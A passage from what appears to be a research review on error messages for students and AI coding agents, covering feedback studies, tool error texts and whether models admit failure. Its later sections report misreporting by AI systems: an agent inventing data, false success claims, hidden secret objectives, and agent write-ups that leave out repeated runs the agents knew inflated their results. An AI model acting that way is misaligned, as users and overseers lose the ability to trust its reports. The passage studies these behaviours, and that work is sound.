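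The fixes were a particular problem in a part of the course that taught technology released after GPT-4o's training data ended. Messages that named up to three problems without fixes cut the number of attempts there by about 20%, while messages that gave one problem with a fix made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that the model could still find the mistake but proposed repairs for an older version of the technology. Students' complaints are consistent with this explanation. Of the 31 messages they marked as poor, 12 suggested something out of date. Twelve, possibly including some of the same messages, wrongly flagged code that followed the course's own examples. In three cases, though, the feedback was right and the student later used it.

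A compiler can't make this mistake, because its messages come from the same version of the rules that rejected the program. A model adds information from elsewhere, which can fill gaps in the compiler's message but can also be wrong. Heickal and Lan (2026) found a similar problem with witnesses in *A Classroom Study of LLM-generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*. In a Python course with 215 students, they randomly gave students a hint in ordinary language, a test case that the model expected their program to fail, or no AI feedback. Students with hints completed more exercises and reached correct solutions faster. The effect of the test cases varied and depended critically on whether the test was valid.

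This is a serious weakness of having a model write witnesses. Nanomaly avoided it by running the student's program. A teacher with a correct solution to the exercise can likewise run the generated tests on it and discard any that it fails.

Length is another likely problem. In the web development course, when a message was about 205 characters longer, the odds that the student's next submission was correct were roughly half as high, and students needed about 21% more attempts afterward. Mihaylova and colleagues rightly do not conclude that shorter messages would have helped. A program with more wrong with it probably gets a longer message and is also harder to repair. Their analysis accounts for differences between exercises and between students, but not for how badly wrong each submission was. To test whether length itself matters, researchers would have to randomly assign students long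 or short versions of the same message.

### Messages that students like

People don't always prefer the error messages that help them most, so researchers need to time them as well as ask for ratings. In the study by Santos and Becker, the expert's messages did best on both time and students' ratings. But in a later experiment by Santos, Salmon and Hammer, which Mihaylova and colleagues describe, participants preferred explanations from the ordinary version of GPT-4o, although they resolved errors faster with explanations from a version that had received extra training for the task.

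One possible reason is that the trained model wrote less. In *Debugging Without Error Messages* (2025), similar training made GPT-3.5's explanations shorter and more relevant but hardly more accurate. People may like a thorough explanation even if they need only one line of it. They may also value understanding the error, which can't be measured by timing them.

Pankiewicz and Baker gave novices in a C# course hints from GPT-4 whenever their code failed to compile. Each hint explained the error, how to fix it and the underlying concept. Of the 25 students who rated the hints, 56% found them very or extremely useful overall. After an error, students with hints also reported feeling focused more often, and confused or frustrated less often, than students without them, though the statistical evidence was marginal. Less frustrated students may be less likely to give up, even if their next repair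 takes just as long.

Students' results while they had the hints were mixed. The researchers compared how often the six most common errors appeared in students' first five submissions to each exercise. Students with hints did slightly worse than the control group on missing semicolons and also worse on undefined names, but better on missing closing parentheses. The semicolon result is not very surprising, because the trials of hand-written messages had also found no significant improvement for that error, and the hint took 15–20 seconds to arrive.

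### After the help stops

Pankiewicz and Baker turned the hints off for the second half of each course module, where the exercises were harder. Students who had received hints made five of the six errors less often than the control group. The exception was an error in converting one type of value to another, which takes more understanding to fix than a missing semicolon. This suggests that students learned something from the hints that they could use later.

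The result needs confirmation. Only 61 of the 97 novices submitted any code, and the researchers compared the error rates on charts without testing whether the differences could be due to chance. Their measure also includes each student's first submission to an exercise, so it mixes avoiding an error with repairing it. That may be the right measure for learning, but it makes it hard to tell how often students fixed their errors when the hints were switched on.

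The web development course gave a less favourable result. Students built a final project in steps, mostly without direct feedback from a model. Those who had received feedback on earlier exercises in the same part of the course solved 95.6% of the project steps, compared with 98.1% for the others. This may be because the feedback went to students who found the course harder, rather than because it made them dependent. Students who later received feedback had already needed more attempts than others on project steps they began before receiving any.

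Teachers who worry about dependence often prefer to make students work out the repair themselves, as the designers of the Lisp tutor GREATERP did. *To Tell or to Ask* (Liding, Osmolovskiy et al., 2026) tested this approach in a randomised trial with 178 students over two semesters. A language model gave some students targeted hints and others Socratic hints, which use questions to lead a student towards the answer. Students given Socratic hints spent more time, made more attempts and repeated more errors, and there was no evidence that they did better in the long term.

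## AI agents as readers of error messages

A hint for a student has to balance a quick repair against what the student learns from it. An agent usually doesn't retain the message after the task ends, so researchers can judge the message by its fix rate and cost alone. They can also repeat the same repair thousands of times and change only the error report, which is hardly possible with people. Two experiments from 2026 did this, one with type errors and one with errors from tools.

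### Taking detail out of a type error

Compiler developers keep messages short because people skim long ones or give up on them. Agents don't get bored, so Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) asked in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents* whether agents would do better with more detail. An ablation removes parts of something to see what each part contributes.

The researchers started with ten correct programs of 54 to 113 lines, including a search tree, a shortest-path algorithm and a small interpreter. They made six faulty copies of each, with one type error per copy. The programs were in Shplait, a teaching language with type inference. Shplait let the researchers control how much the type checker reported, or turn the checker off. Because type inference can detect a conflict far from its origin, the checker reported the wrong line for 21 of the 60 faulty programs and was off by up to 44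 lines.

One fault is in a function that lists the keys of a search tree in order. It should join two lists with `append`, but the faulty copy uses `cons`, which puts a single item at the front of a list:

```
cons(avl_inorder(l), cons(k, avl_inorder(r)))
```

For each fault, the agent received one of four reports:

- **Test failures only.** The type checker is off, and the report lists the tests that failed. One of them produced `[[], 5]` instead of `[5]`.
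- **Conflicting types.** The report is `Int vs. Listof(Int)`, a whole number against a list of whole numbers.
- **Location.** The report adds the expression where the checker detected the conflict, here `cons` on line 87.
- **Full record.** The report adds all the other expressions in the chain of comparisons that led to the conflict. Here there are nine, and the faulty `cons` is third.

The agent used Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, a small open model that can run on a laptop. It tried to repair each of the 60 programs ten times with each report, for 2,400 trials in all. A repair counted only if the program passed its tests. In an earlier version of the experiment, some faults were in code that no test ran, so the agent could pass the tests with any value of the right type. The researchers therefore made sure every fault caused at least five tests to fail.

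They later repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model from Anthropic, on the original programs and on copies in which meaningless two-letter names replaced all the meaningful ones.

| Report | Qwen | Haiku | Haiku, names removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test failures only | 33.5% | 92.8% | 62.8% |
| Conflicting types | 41.7% | 93.3% | 54.0% |
| Location | 47.8% | 94.2% | 65.8% |
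| Full record | 52.8% | 95.7% | 69.7% |

Qwen's fix rate rose with every addition (trend test, p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁸). When Qwen succeeded, it was usually on its first edit, so the extra detail seems to have improved its first guess rather than its later corrections. The full record added only about 3% to the text the model had to read, and the lists of failed tests were much longer than any of the type errors.

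The p-value overstates how certain the result is, because it was calculated as if the ten runs on each program were separate evidence, and they often came out alike. When each program is counted once, the full record did better than test failures on 35 of the 60 programs and worse on 13, which is fairly strong evidence that the type error helped. The full record did better than the location alone on 25 programs and worse on 17, a difference that another set of programs could easily have reversed.

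Krishnamurthi and Flatt also admit to a bug. The report that was meant to give only the conflicting types also included a location whenever the next level included two. The comparison between those levels therefore measures the effect of adding a second location rather than of having any location. At the lowest level, the checker was off, but the agent was still prompted to fix a type error. This mismatch between the prompt and the report may explain some of the gap between test failures and type errors.

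### When more detail made things worse

The averages hide some large reversals. This table shows how often Qwen repaired five of the faults in ten attempts.

| Fault | Test failures | Types | Location | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search tree, no. 3 (the `cons` fault) | 8 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Polynomials, no. 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Shortest paths, no. 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Huffman coding, no. 6 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
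| Queue, no. 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

For the `cons` fault, the reported location was exactly right, but the full record obscured it among eight other expressions. For the queue, only the full record helped much. The paper doesn't analyse these cases individually. The researchers noticed no obvious connection between the fix rate and the distance from the reported line to the mistake, but they hadn't planned to study this and didn't test it.

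Meaningful names helped Haiku far more than detailed error reports did. Removing the names lowered its score by 26 to 39 percentage points, while providing the full record instead of test failures raised it by 3 points with names and 7 without. Unlike a solver, a language model can use the name `sumList` to work out what a student intended. Even without names, Haiku often recognised the algorithm and wrote, for example, that the code appeared to implement Dijkstra's method for shortest paths.

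Without names, the conflicting types alone were less useful than test failures. One likely reason is that a failed test shows what the program should produce, which the names no longer suggest, while a pair of types shows only that two parts of the program disagree.

Once the agent had removed a type error, the program nearly always worked. Of 872 Qwen trials that ended with a program the type checker accepted, 854 (97.9%) also passed every test. But each program had been correct before the researchers changed one thing, so undoing that change was enough. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, where models wrote C programs from scratch, access to a compiler raised the share that compiled by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. But the compiler's messages could help only with failures it detects. In a manual check of three of the 699 tasks across all 16 models, the number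 of correct programs rose only from 12 to 16 out of 48.

Krishnamurthi and Flatt suggest that languages offer two kinds of error report, a short one for people and a detailed one for agents. They call their results very preliminary, and the benefit of the full record over a single location is too uncertain to determine how detailed the report for agents should be. But an agent can ask for more text with very little effort, so the idea is easy to try.

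### Error messages from tools

An agent can read and change the code that causes a type error, but a tool can also fail for reasons the agent cannot see, such as an expired login. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu examined what tools' error messages contain, then tested how agents respond to them.

In a survey of 150 servers, nearly all of the 3,001 error messages stated a cause, and 949 also gave a next step. About half of these steps were right only under conditions the server couldn't observe, such as the caller having a terminal. The problem was worst for credential errors, where 62 of 67 steps required a terminal command, a configuration change or a visit to a web page. For rate limits, which cap how often a caller may use a service, 20 of 30 steps were to wait and retry, and none named the call to repeat. AI agents classified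 the messages from the servers' source code, so the counts may contain some errors.

For the experiment, Xu and Wu took tasks from an existing benchmark and replayed each one up to a chosen tool call. They made that call fail, returned one of six error texts, and let the agent continue from the same saved state. If an agent's login had expired while it was creating a support ticket, the texts were:

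1. A bare notice: "Operation failed."
2. The cause: "create_ticket rejected the call: no authenticated session exists."
3. The cause and a correct step in general terms: "Please re-authorize to continue."
4. The cause and a correct step that names a tool: "Call ticket_login first."
5. The cause and a wrong step that the agent can take: "Call close_ticket first."
6. The cause and a step that the agent can't take: "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth", which is a terminal command.

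The benchmark had 24 scenarios for each of seven types of failure. Five OpenAI models tried every scenario three times with each text, which made 15,120 trials. The models could use only the benchmark's tools and had no terminal, browser or clock. A trial counted as a recovery if everything the tools controlled ended up in the state the task required. The table gives the average recovery rate in per cent, with the texts numbered as above.

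| Failure | 1. Notice | 2. Cause | 3. Correct | 4. Correct | 5. Wrong | 6. Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent resource | 98 | 98 | 97 | 97 | 99 | 98 |
| Required field left out | 86 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 87 | 86 |
| Value in the wrong unit or format | 83 | 79 | 82 | 82 | 81 | 81 |
| Call to the wrong tool | 80 | 81 | 82 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Expired login credentials | 61 | 82 | 84 | 84 | 81 | 45 |
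| Rate limit | 59 | 5 | 6 | 88 | 66 | 8 |
| Missing permission | 0 | 0 | 28 | 53 | 0 | 0 |

### Where the wording made no difference

For the first four types of failure, the recovery rate stayed within four points of the rate with the bare notice, whether the text gave a correct next step or a wrong one.

These were mistakes in the agent's own call. An agent that had sent "40 gallons" to a tool that needed a number could see the problem in the call and send 40 once it knew the call had failed. So even an accurate, well-worded message was not actionable here, because it added nothing to the bare notice of failure. The other three types depended on things the agent couldn't see, and for those the text of the message made a very large difference.

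Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, found a similar divide among coding agents. He planted faults in changes to open-source projects and gave three Claude models either no outside help or findings from a commercial checker, each with a location and a repair goal. When the fault was visible in the code, the models repaired it in at least 14 of 15 attempts without help. When it broke a project rule that the code didn't reveal, they succeeded in 5 to 19 of 45 attempts without the findings and 35 to 45 with them. These counts exclude attempts in which an agent merely deleted the file with the fault. The size of the benefit is uncertain because Wynter's company sells the checker and agents without its findings had a broader assignment. Still, a report plausibly helps most when it contains something the reader can't find elsewhere.

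Wording can also make little difference when the original message contains the necessary facts. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) cites an experiment with agents that write database queries. Raw database errors helped the agents about as much as messages that related the error to the structure of the database.

### A step the agent cannot take

When credentials had expired, adding a terminal command to an error message that stated the cause cut the average recovery rate from 82% to 45%. The agents had logged in earlier in the conversation, so they had the password and a tool for logging in with it. The table shows each model's recovery rates in per cent. GPT-6 Astra is the largest of the GPT-6 models and GPT-6 Luna the smallest.

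| Model | Credentials: cause only | With terminal command | With login tool | Rate limit: "Wait before retrying." | With the call to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 58 | 85 | 4 | 78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92 | 57 | 89 | 7 | 99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85 | 46 | 82 | 8 | 96 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75 | 6 | 75 | 11 | 89 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83 | 57 | 88 | 1 | 79 |

With the terminal command, GPT-5.5 scored 18 points lower and GPT-6 Astra scored 69 points lower. GPT-6 Astra ended its turn without a repair in 68 of its 72 trials with the command. In 48 of those, it left the matter to the user, for example by asking them to sign in again.

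Xu and Wu call this literal compliance. The agent treats the suggested step as the repair, finds that it can't carry out that step, and gives up on a repair that its own tools could make. They connect this to OpenAI's advice for developers, which warns that GPT-6 Astra can take written limits too seriously and may hand work back early. Older models were more likely to ignore the command and log in.

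This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The five models differ in many ways, and all come from one company. The pattern also doesn't appear with rate limits. When told "Wait before retrying," every model nearly always stopped, and GPT-6 Astra did slightly better than the rest. The evidence that the most capable model loses most therefore comes from one kind of instruction in 24 scenarios. Still, the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

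Telling agents accurately that they had reached a rate limit lowered their recovery rate. When the message was only "Operation failed.", agents often tried again, and 59% of trials recovered. When told about the rate limit, most agents stopped, and 5% of trials recovered. Stopping is still a reasonable response to a rate limit, since an immediate retry always worked in this experiment but might not with a real service. Asking the user to sign in also counts as a failure in the recovery rate, although some users would prefer to be asked.

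### Rewriting the step or deleting it

A server's developer can replace the step with a call to one of the server's own tools. For expired credentials, naming the login tool gave a recovery rate of 84%, hardly better than stating the cause alone, although the agents needed slightly fewer calls. For rate limits, naming the call to repeat raised the recovery rate from 6% to 88%. The instruction to call something seems to have mattered most, because even a step that named the wrong tool led to recovery in 66% of trials.

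An agent's developer usually can't change other people's servers, but can delete the next step from an error message before the agent reads it. Xu and Wu had GPT-6 Luna do this with a short prompt, and it left exactly the cause statement in all 96 test messages. Recovery after the terminal command rose from 45% to 82%. Deleting a correct step from a credential error made almost no difference. Processing all 949 surveyed messages that contained a next step cost nine cents.

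Deleting the suggested step from an error message works only if the cause already makes the repair clear. For a missing permission or a rate limit, agents that knew only the cause nearly always stopped, so deleting a correct step would remove the only useful part of the message. Agent developers would have to limit a filter that deletes these steps to credential errors, or first check whether the step names a tool the agent has.

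Woo and colleagues describe another experiment that supports naming the available actions. Software checked each action an agent proposed. Listing the permitted alternatives in the feedback raised one model's repaired tasks from 14 to 36 out of 50.

### How much text an agent can use

An agent can read a long message without losing patience, but irrelevant text can still mislead it. In *FeedbackEval*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had five language models repair 572 faulty Python programs using six kinds of error report, with one attempt at each repair.

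| Report | Average fix rate |
|---|---|
| Failed tests, linter warnings, a bare notice and expert advice together | 63.6% |
| "Expert" advice from a model that had seen the correct program | 62.9% |
| Failed tests | 57.9% |
| A bare notice that the code is wrong | 53.1% |
| Linter warnings | 49.2% |
| Advice from a model that had not seen the correct program | 48.8% |

Warnings from a linter, which looks for suspicious or untidy code without running it, led to fewer repairs than the bare notice. In one program, a function call had too many arguments. The linter flagged some unused arguments, and the model edited those but left the faulty call in place. Advice from a model that hadn't seen the solution was often wrong and had a similar effect. A long report may not be a problem for an agent, but irrelevant warnings can still mislead it, so the precision Wrenn and Krishnamurthi describe matters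 for agents too.

Adding text to an error report may stop helping at some point, even when the text is relevant. On the 178 programs that came from real projects, expert advice alone did slightly better than the combined report, 58.4% against 56.4%. Dai and colleagues suggest that the longer report diluted the important part. The strongest of the five models did equally well with both, so models may handle longer reports better as they improve. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) tested repair hints at five levels of detail. The middle level gave the highest rate of successful edits, 87.5%, and the paper attributes the poorer results of the two longest to scattered attention.

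Reporting an error earlier can shorten the report without omitting anything important. In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks a Rust program while a model is still writing it. An ordinary compiler rejects any unfinished program, so the system first makes a temporary copy, closes its open brackets and fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type. If the compiler still finds an error that no later code could resolve, the model stops and receives the error and what it has written so far.

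In one study, seven models translated C into Rust and wrote code using recently changed libraries. Without feedback, 65.9% of the programs failed to compile. When the compiler checked each finished file and the model could revise it, the failure rate fell to 20.7%. Adding checks during writing reduced it to 13.1%, with the same limit on the number of attempts. The share of programs that passed their tests rose less, from about 60% to 63% on average.

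Rust's messages were worded essentially the same in both systems. But a report on a finished file contained 13.8 messages on average, and sometimes several hundred. A report during writing averaged 5.5 messages and typically arrived 3 lines after the error instead of 89. The model therefore had fewer follow-on errors to sort through and had written less code that relied on the mistake. The experiment can't separate these two benefits. *Trellis*, which also checks code during an edit, raised the share of changed files that compiled from 84.4% to 94.9% for one model, but only from 96.3% to 98.9% for another that already made few such errors.

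### How agents differ from people

Like agents, people can follow a message too literally. The DrRacket student typed the word `name` into the highlighted code, and many of the participants in Barik's `sublist` task deleted the annotation, as Eclipse had proposed. Among people, beginners are probably the most prone to this, because experts have more reason to distrust the message. But Xu and Wu's credential results suggest that more capable agents may be more prone to it, at least when they are trained to give written instructions a lot of weight.

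An agent's response also depends on where the text appears in the conversation, which has no close equivalent for a person reading a screen. Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models with the same guidance in different places. When a failure couldn't be repaired, Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases without any guidance. Deleting the failed call and attaching a note about it to the user's original request reduced this to 2%. Keeping the failed call and putting the same note in a new message after it raised it to 100%. For a smaller Llama model, adding "Do not call any tool again." to the note in the original request had no effect. The two placements made almost no difference on average for the other models, so developers would need to test their own.

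The actions available to the reader probably matter most. A developer can open a terminal, sign in on a web page or wait a minute. A coding agent can often run commands too, but an agent inside a chat application may be able to call only the tools it has been given. This complicates Krishnamurthi and Flatt's proposal of separate reports for people and agents. A compiler can have a setting for choosing between the two, but a server that receives a tool call can't determine what kind of reader will get its reply. Agents also differ from one another as much as they differ from people. An error message can serve all these readers by suggesting a next step that uses one of the server's own tools.

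When no tool can repair a failure, an agent can still tell the user about it. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent tasks that required data from a service it couldn't access. When a note explained that the agent couldn't fix the problem and should tell the user, the agent reported the lack of access in all 12 runs. Without the note, it reported the problem in 7 runs, and in 5 runs it wrote a results file with invented data.

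## Whether models admit that they failed

The most basic self-report is a bare notice of failure. Without it, the user may not realise that anything needs repair. In Woo and colleagues' experiment, the coding agent wrote a file of invented data, so the user received what looked like a finished task.

When a type checker finds a conflict, it can't leave it unreported, because the same check triggers the error message. In a language model, detecting a mistake and reporting it are separate steps, and either can go wrong.

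*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) measures failure disclosure, the share of failed attempts in which a model acknowledges that it failed. Disclosure differs from accuracy, since two models can fail equally often while only one admits it. It also differs from confidence, which a model can express before anyone knows the result, and from self-correction, since a model can admit a mistake it can't fix.

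### Puzzles with a checkable answer

The researchers mainly used Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing four given numbers, using each exactly once. With 3, 5, 18 and 19 and a target of 10, one solution is 5 × (3 − (19 − 18)). Software can check any answer exactly, so the researchers know which attempts failed.

Failed attempts ended in one of three ways, and the paper gives an example of each using these four numbers:

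- **Disclosure:** after trying several combinations, the model wrote "No exact solution turned up in this search." This was true, although a solution exists.
- **Silence:** the model submitted `18 + 19 - 3 * 5`, which equals 22, without comment.
- **False success claim:** the model wrote that 18 − 5 = 13 and 13 − 3 = 10, added "Yes!", and submitted `18 - 5 - 3 + 5`. This equals 15 and uses the 5 twice.

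The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers first trained it on 865 correct solutions and 135 honest failure reports, so it could already admit failure before the main part of the experiment began.

They then trained the model with reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to each puzzle, and software rewarded only the correct ones. Neither admitting a failure nor hiding one earned a reward. Training made the text of correct answers more likely and the text of incorrect ones less likely. If all eight answers failed, the model learned nothing from that puzzle. Each run had 300 steps, with four puzzles per step.

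### Twenty runs of the same training

Feng and colleagues repeated this training 20 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the puzzles and the model's random choices while writing. They tested each model on 20 puzzles, with 24 attempts at each. The solve rate ranged from 34% to 49%, but failure disclosure, the share of failures a model admitted, ranged from 26% to 90%. A developer who looked only at solve rates would miss how much the models differed in admitting failure.

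Average disclosure hardly changed, going from 68% before reinforcement learning to 63% afterwards. Ten runs ended above the starting level and ten below. There was no visible relationship between how often a model solved the puzzles and how often it admitted failure.

The 20 test puzzles were ones that the starting model had failed and admitted failing, which could have exaggerated the spread. But on 80 other puzzles, disclosure ranged from 12% to 88%. A more serious concern is that the main measure relies on phrases such as "unable to find" and "closest", so it can miss admissions worded differently. Under the broadest definition of an admission, the standard deviation across runs fell from 18.5 percentage points to 11.3, so differences in wording probably explain some of the apparent variation in honesty. The lower figure is still more than twice the 4.7 points for the solve rate.

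### How nearly identical runs drift apart

The differences appeared even when the researchers kept the random seed and the order of the puzzles fixed, and changed only how the software divided each step's calculations into smaller batches. Dividing them differently changes the order in which numbers are added, and because computers round the results of arithmetic, a different order can give a slightly different total. Across six ways of dividing the calculations, disclosure ranged from 19% to 85% and the solve rate from 33% to 46%. When the researchers repeated a run with the same settings, they got an identical model.

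They also tested whether a run's behaviour is settled halfway through training. They saved the complete state of one run at step 150, made ten copies, and continued training each with different random choices in the model's writing. By step 300, the copies disclosed between 11% and 88% of their failures. This was the most extreme of eight such experiments, four of which tracked a neutral phrase instead of an admission. In the other three that tracked admissions, the highest and lowest copies were 27 to 36 percentage points apart. So a model that admits most of its failures halfway through training may stop doing so by the end.

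Models may fail to admit failure because training accidentally penalizes admissions. A failure report always appears in an incorrect answer, so when training makes that answer less likely, it makes the report's words less likely too. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, protecting those words from the penalty raised disclosure by 19 points. Follow-up experiments with 15 to 20 pairs found no clear effect, and the protection didn't reliably make the runs more alike.

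The researchers found better support for a more general explanation, that behaviour drifts when training doesn't determine when it should occur. They put the phrase "Thanks for the question." into a random half of the initial training examples. After reinforcement learning, some runs never used the phrase and others used it in up to 90% of their answers. In a second version, every puzzle ended with "Marker: A" or "Marker: B", and the training examples used the phrase only after A. Nineteen of the 20 runs followed this rule perfectly, and the other was right more than 99% of the time.

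That can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also trained models to mark their failures with a meaningless sentence. "A copper kettle rests on the kitchen shelf" appeared after 59–94% of failures, depending on the run, while "Roses are red, violets are blue" appeared after 10–91%. Both sentences had the same role, so the exact words seem to matter too, but the experiments don't show why.

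### Where an admission breaks down

To admit a failure, a model has to check its answer, reach a point where a report could begin, start the report and complete it. In a task with 4 × 4 number grids, the problem was the first step, because the models rarely checked their grids until the researchers added examples of checking to the training.

In Countdown, the models nearly always reached a point where they could have reported the failure, but differed widely in what they wrote next. The researchers cut failed answers off at that point and let the models continue from there. Restarting without adding anything raised the average admission rate from 71% to 76%. Adding a blank line raised it to 83% and more than halved the spread between runs. Every failure report in the initial training examples began a new paragraph, so the blank line was a strong cue to report failure.

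Adding a message that a verifier had found the attempt incorrect made no clear further difference, but supplying the first two words of an admission raised the rate by about 14 points compared with the blank line alone. This suggests that the models mainly had trouble starting the report, rather than lacking the information that they had failed. However, a model this small may not have used the verifier's message. The opening words also nearly commit the model to finishing the sentence, whether or not it has recognised a mistake.

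The weak point depends on the format of the reports. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, wrote its admissions in the middle of a paragraph, so a blank line wasn't the relevant cue. Two of its runs that rarely disclosed failures disclosed them in 97% and 100% of cases once the researchers supplied enough of the opening.

### A penalty for drifting

If reinforcement learning lets the habit of admitting failure drift, one remedy is to keep the model close to where it started. Feng and colleagues added a penalty on answers that were incorrect but in the right format. For each piece of text in such an answer, let *r* be the natural logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives it, divided by the probability that the current model gives it. The penalty is proportional to

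*e*<sup>*r*</sup> − *r* − 1,

which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the starting model gave a word a 10% chance and the current model gives it 5%, for example, *r* is about 0.69 and the expression equals about 0.31.

The table shows how failed attempts ended, averaged across runs, with the range in brackets. Its definition of an admission is broader than the one used for the 26–90% figures above, and it differs slightly between the two model sizes.

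| | Admitted failure | Ended silently | Claimed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 69% (37–91%) | 14% (0–51%) | 18% (9–28%) |
| With the penalty | 72% (49–83%) | 10% (0–32%) | 18% (8–28%) |
| 7 billion parameters | 52% (4–94%) | 21% (0–46%) | 27% (2–59%) |
| With the penalty | 84% (71–97%) | 2% (0–6%) | 14% (3–28%) |

The penalty roughly halved the spread of disclosure for the smaller model but didn't reduce its false success claims. For the larger model, it nearly eliminated silence and halved the false claims. A false claim is probably worse for the user than silence, because it gives them a reason not to check.

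The penalty that produced this stability also lowered the smaller model's solve rate, by 6 percentage points on Countdown and by 8 on a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid. Part of the benefit on Countdown came from slower learning, because runs without the penalty were more alike when they had reached the same solve rate. The larger model solved 7 points more with the penalty, but the researchers tested it on only one task and don't conclude that the penalty is harmless at larger sizes.

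Protecting only the report would be less demanding, but a penalty on just the 16 pieces of text around its start had no detectable effect on the spread. A penalty on the failed reasoning that preceded the report worked about as well as the full penalty and was as demanding.

A developer could instead reward the model directly for admitting failure. In the paper's small experiments, this sometimes restored admissions, but only while the model still occasionally made them. It did not work on programming tasks where the model had stopped reporting failures altogether, because there were no admissions to reinforce.

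### Larger models and longer training

The instability was not specific to Qwen or to Countdown. These are the ranges without the penalty:

| Model and task | Runs | Solve rate | Failure disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| OLMo 1B, Countdown | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 46–61% | 0–99% |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 19 | 15–56% | 0–77% |
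| Qwen 32B, Countdown | 8 | 30–62% | 6–63% |

The three sets of runs with small models support the conclusion that ability was reproducible but honesty about failure wasn't. The contrast is less clear for the larger models, which also varied a lot in ability. The 32B model had no initial training on failure reports and admitted failures only because the prompt asked it to. Its disclosure figures are probably too low, since correcting them by reading the answers gives a range of 17–100%.

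Some other models, including a small Gemma model, didn't show the same large spread, but the researchers trained each of them only about three times. Longer training had mixed results. After three runs of the 1.5B model continued to step 600, two never admitted failure and the third did so 4% of the time. Five runs of the 7B model admitted failure at rates from 0% to 92%.

Even the 32B model is far weaker than the agents people now use for programming and research. Developers also train those agents on many kinds of task and may reward honesty directly. We therefore don't know how much disclosure varies between training runs of a leading model. To find out, a company would have to repeat at least part of an expensive training process several times.

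### Teaching a model to admit false answers

Supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples, can teach it to admit errors in situations very different from those examples. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) introduced self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer from the model and once with a false one. In both versions, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

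The researchers trained GPT-4.1, then one of OpenAI's main models, on these 770 examples. The training covered both the false answers and the admissions, so the model learned to make mistakes and then admit them. On new questions, it gave false answers 39% of the time, but was 96% accurate when asked whether an answer was true.

They then tested whether the model would admit to something more serious. In four simulated tasks, its instructions gave it a secret objective and told it to keep that objective confidential. In one, the model had to book flights for visitors but choose only American Airlines, even when other flights were much cheaper. After each task, the researchers asked the model whether it was pursuing a secret objective.

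The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective. The retrained model nearly always admitted to one when it had one and almost never did when it had none, giving it an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.98 out of 1. Under further questioning, the retrained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. In three of the four tasks, the retrained model revealed just as much when its instructions included an innocent cover story.

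When the researchers supplied the false answers as part of the conversation and trained the model only on the admissions, it no longer revealed any details of its secret objectives. For the training to work, the model apparently had to learn to admit mistakes it would make itself.

The second experiment used hard questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers trained the model to call that answer false, which was accurate. Training it to call the answer true, which matched what it seemed to believe, restored much of the benefit. The method therefore seems to teach a model to say what it already believes, so there is no reason to expect it to reveal mistakes the model hasn't noticed.

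The results are impressive for so few examples, but the secret objectives were written in the model's instructions, so the model could report them by repeating that text. An objective acquired during training might be harder for a model to put into words. The model also admitted things only when asked, and it issued more denials when the questioning started with an open question instead of a multiple-choice one. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the model would volunteer that it had failed at a task.

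The training also had a side effect: it reduced how often the model followed the developer's instructions over a conflicting user request, from 72% to 61%. This may partly explain why the model disobeyed the instruction to keep its objective secret. It still carried out the secret objectives as often as before. One way to avoid side effects is to leave the working agent unchanged and question a separately trained copy about the agent's transcript. This copy was slightly worse at detecting secret objectives, but it could no longer reliably recognize the cover stories as false.

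### Write-ups that leave out what the agent knew

Current agents can detect a problem with their work and still not report it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new method for training language models. Sol's method achieved 15% of the improvement of a recent method by human researchers, and Fable's gave no improvement.

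Their write-ups gave a better impression. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Yet its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the results, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or that they drew on existing work.

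Owen and Bye don't regard the write-ups as directly untrue, and they aren't sure whether the agents intended to cheat. But the omissions would mislead a reader who relied on them, much as a false claim of success would. The experiment covered only two agents and one task, so it can't show how common this is. The transcripts do rule out one innocent explanation, that the agents had no idea the repeated runs were a problem.

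A newer model may have a related problem. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative forum post, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, and that the differences changed what the solutions did.

### Mistakes that agents don't notice

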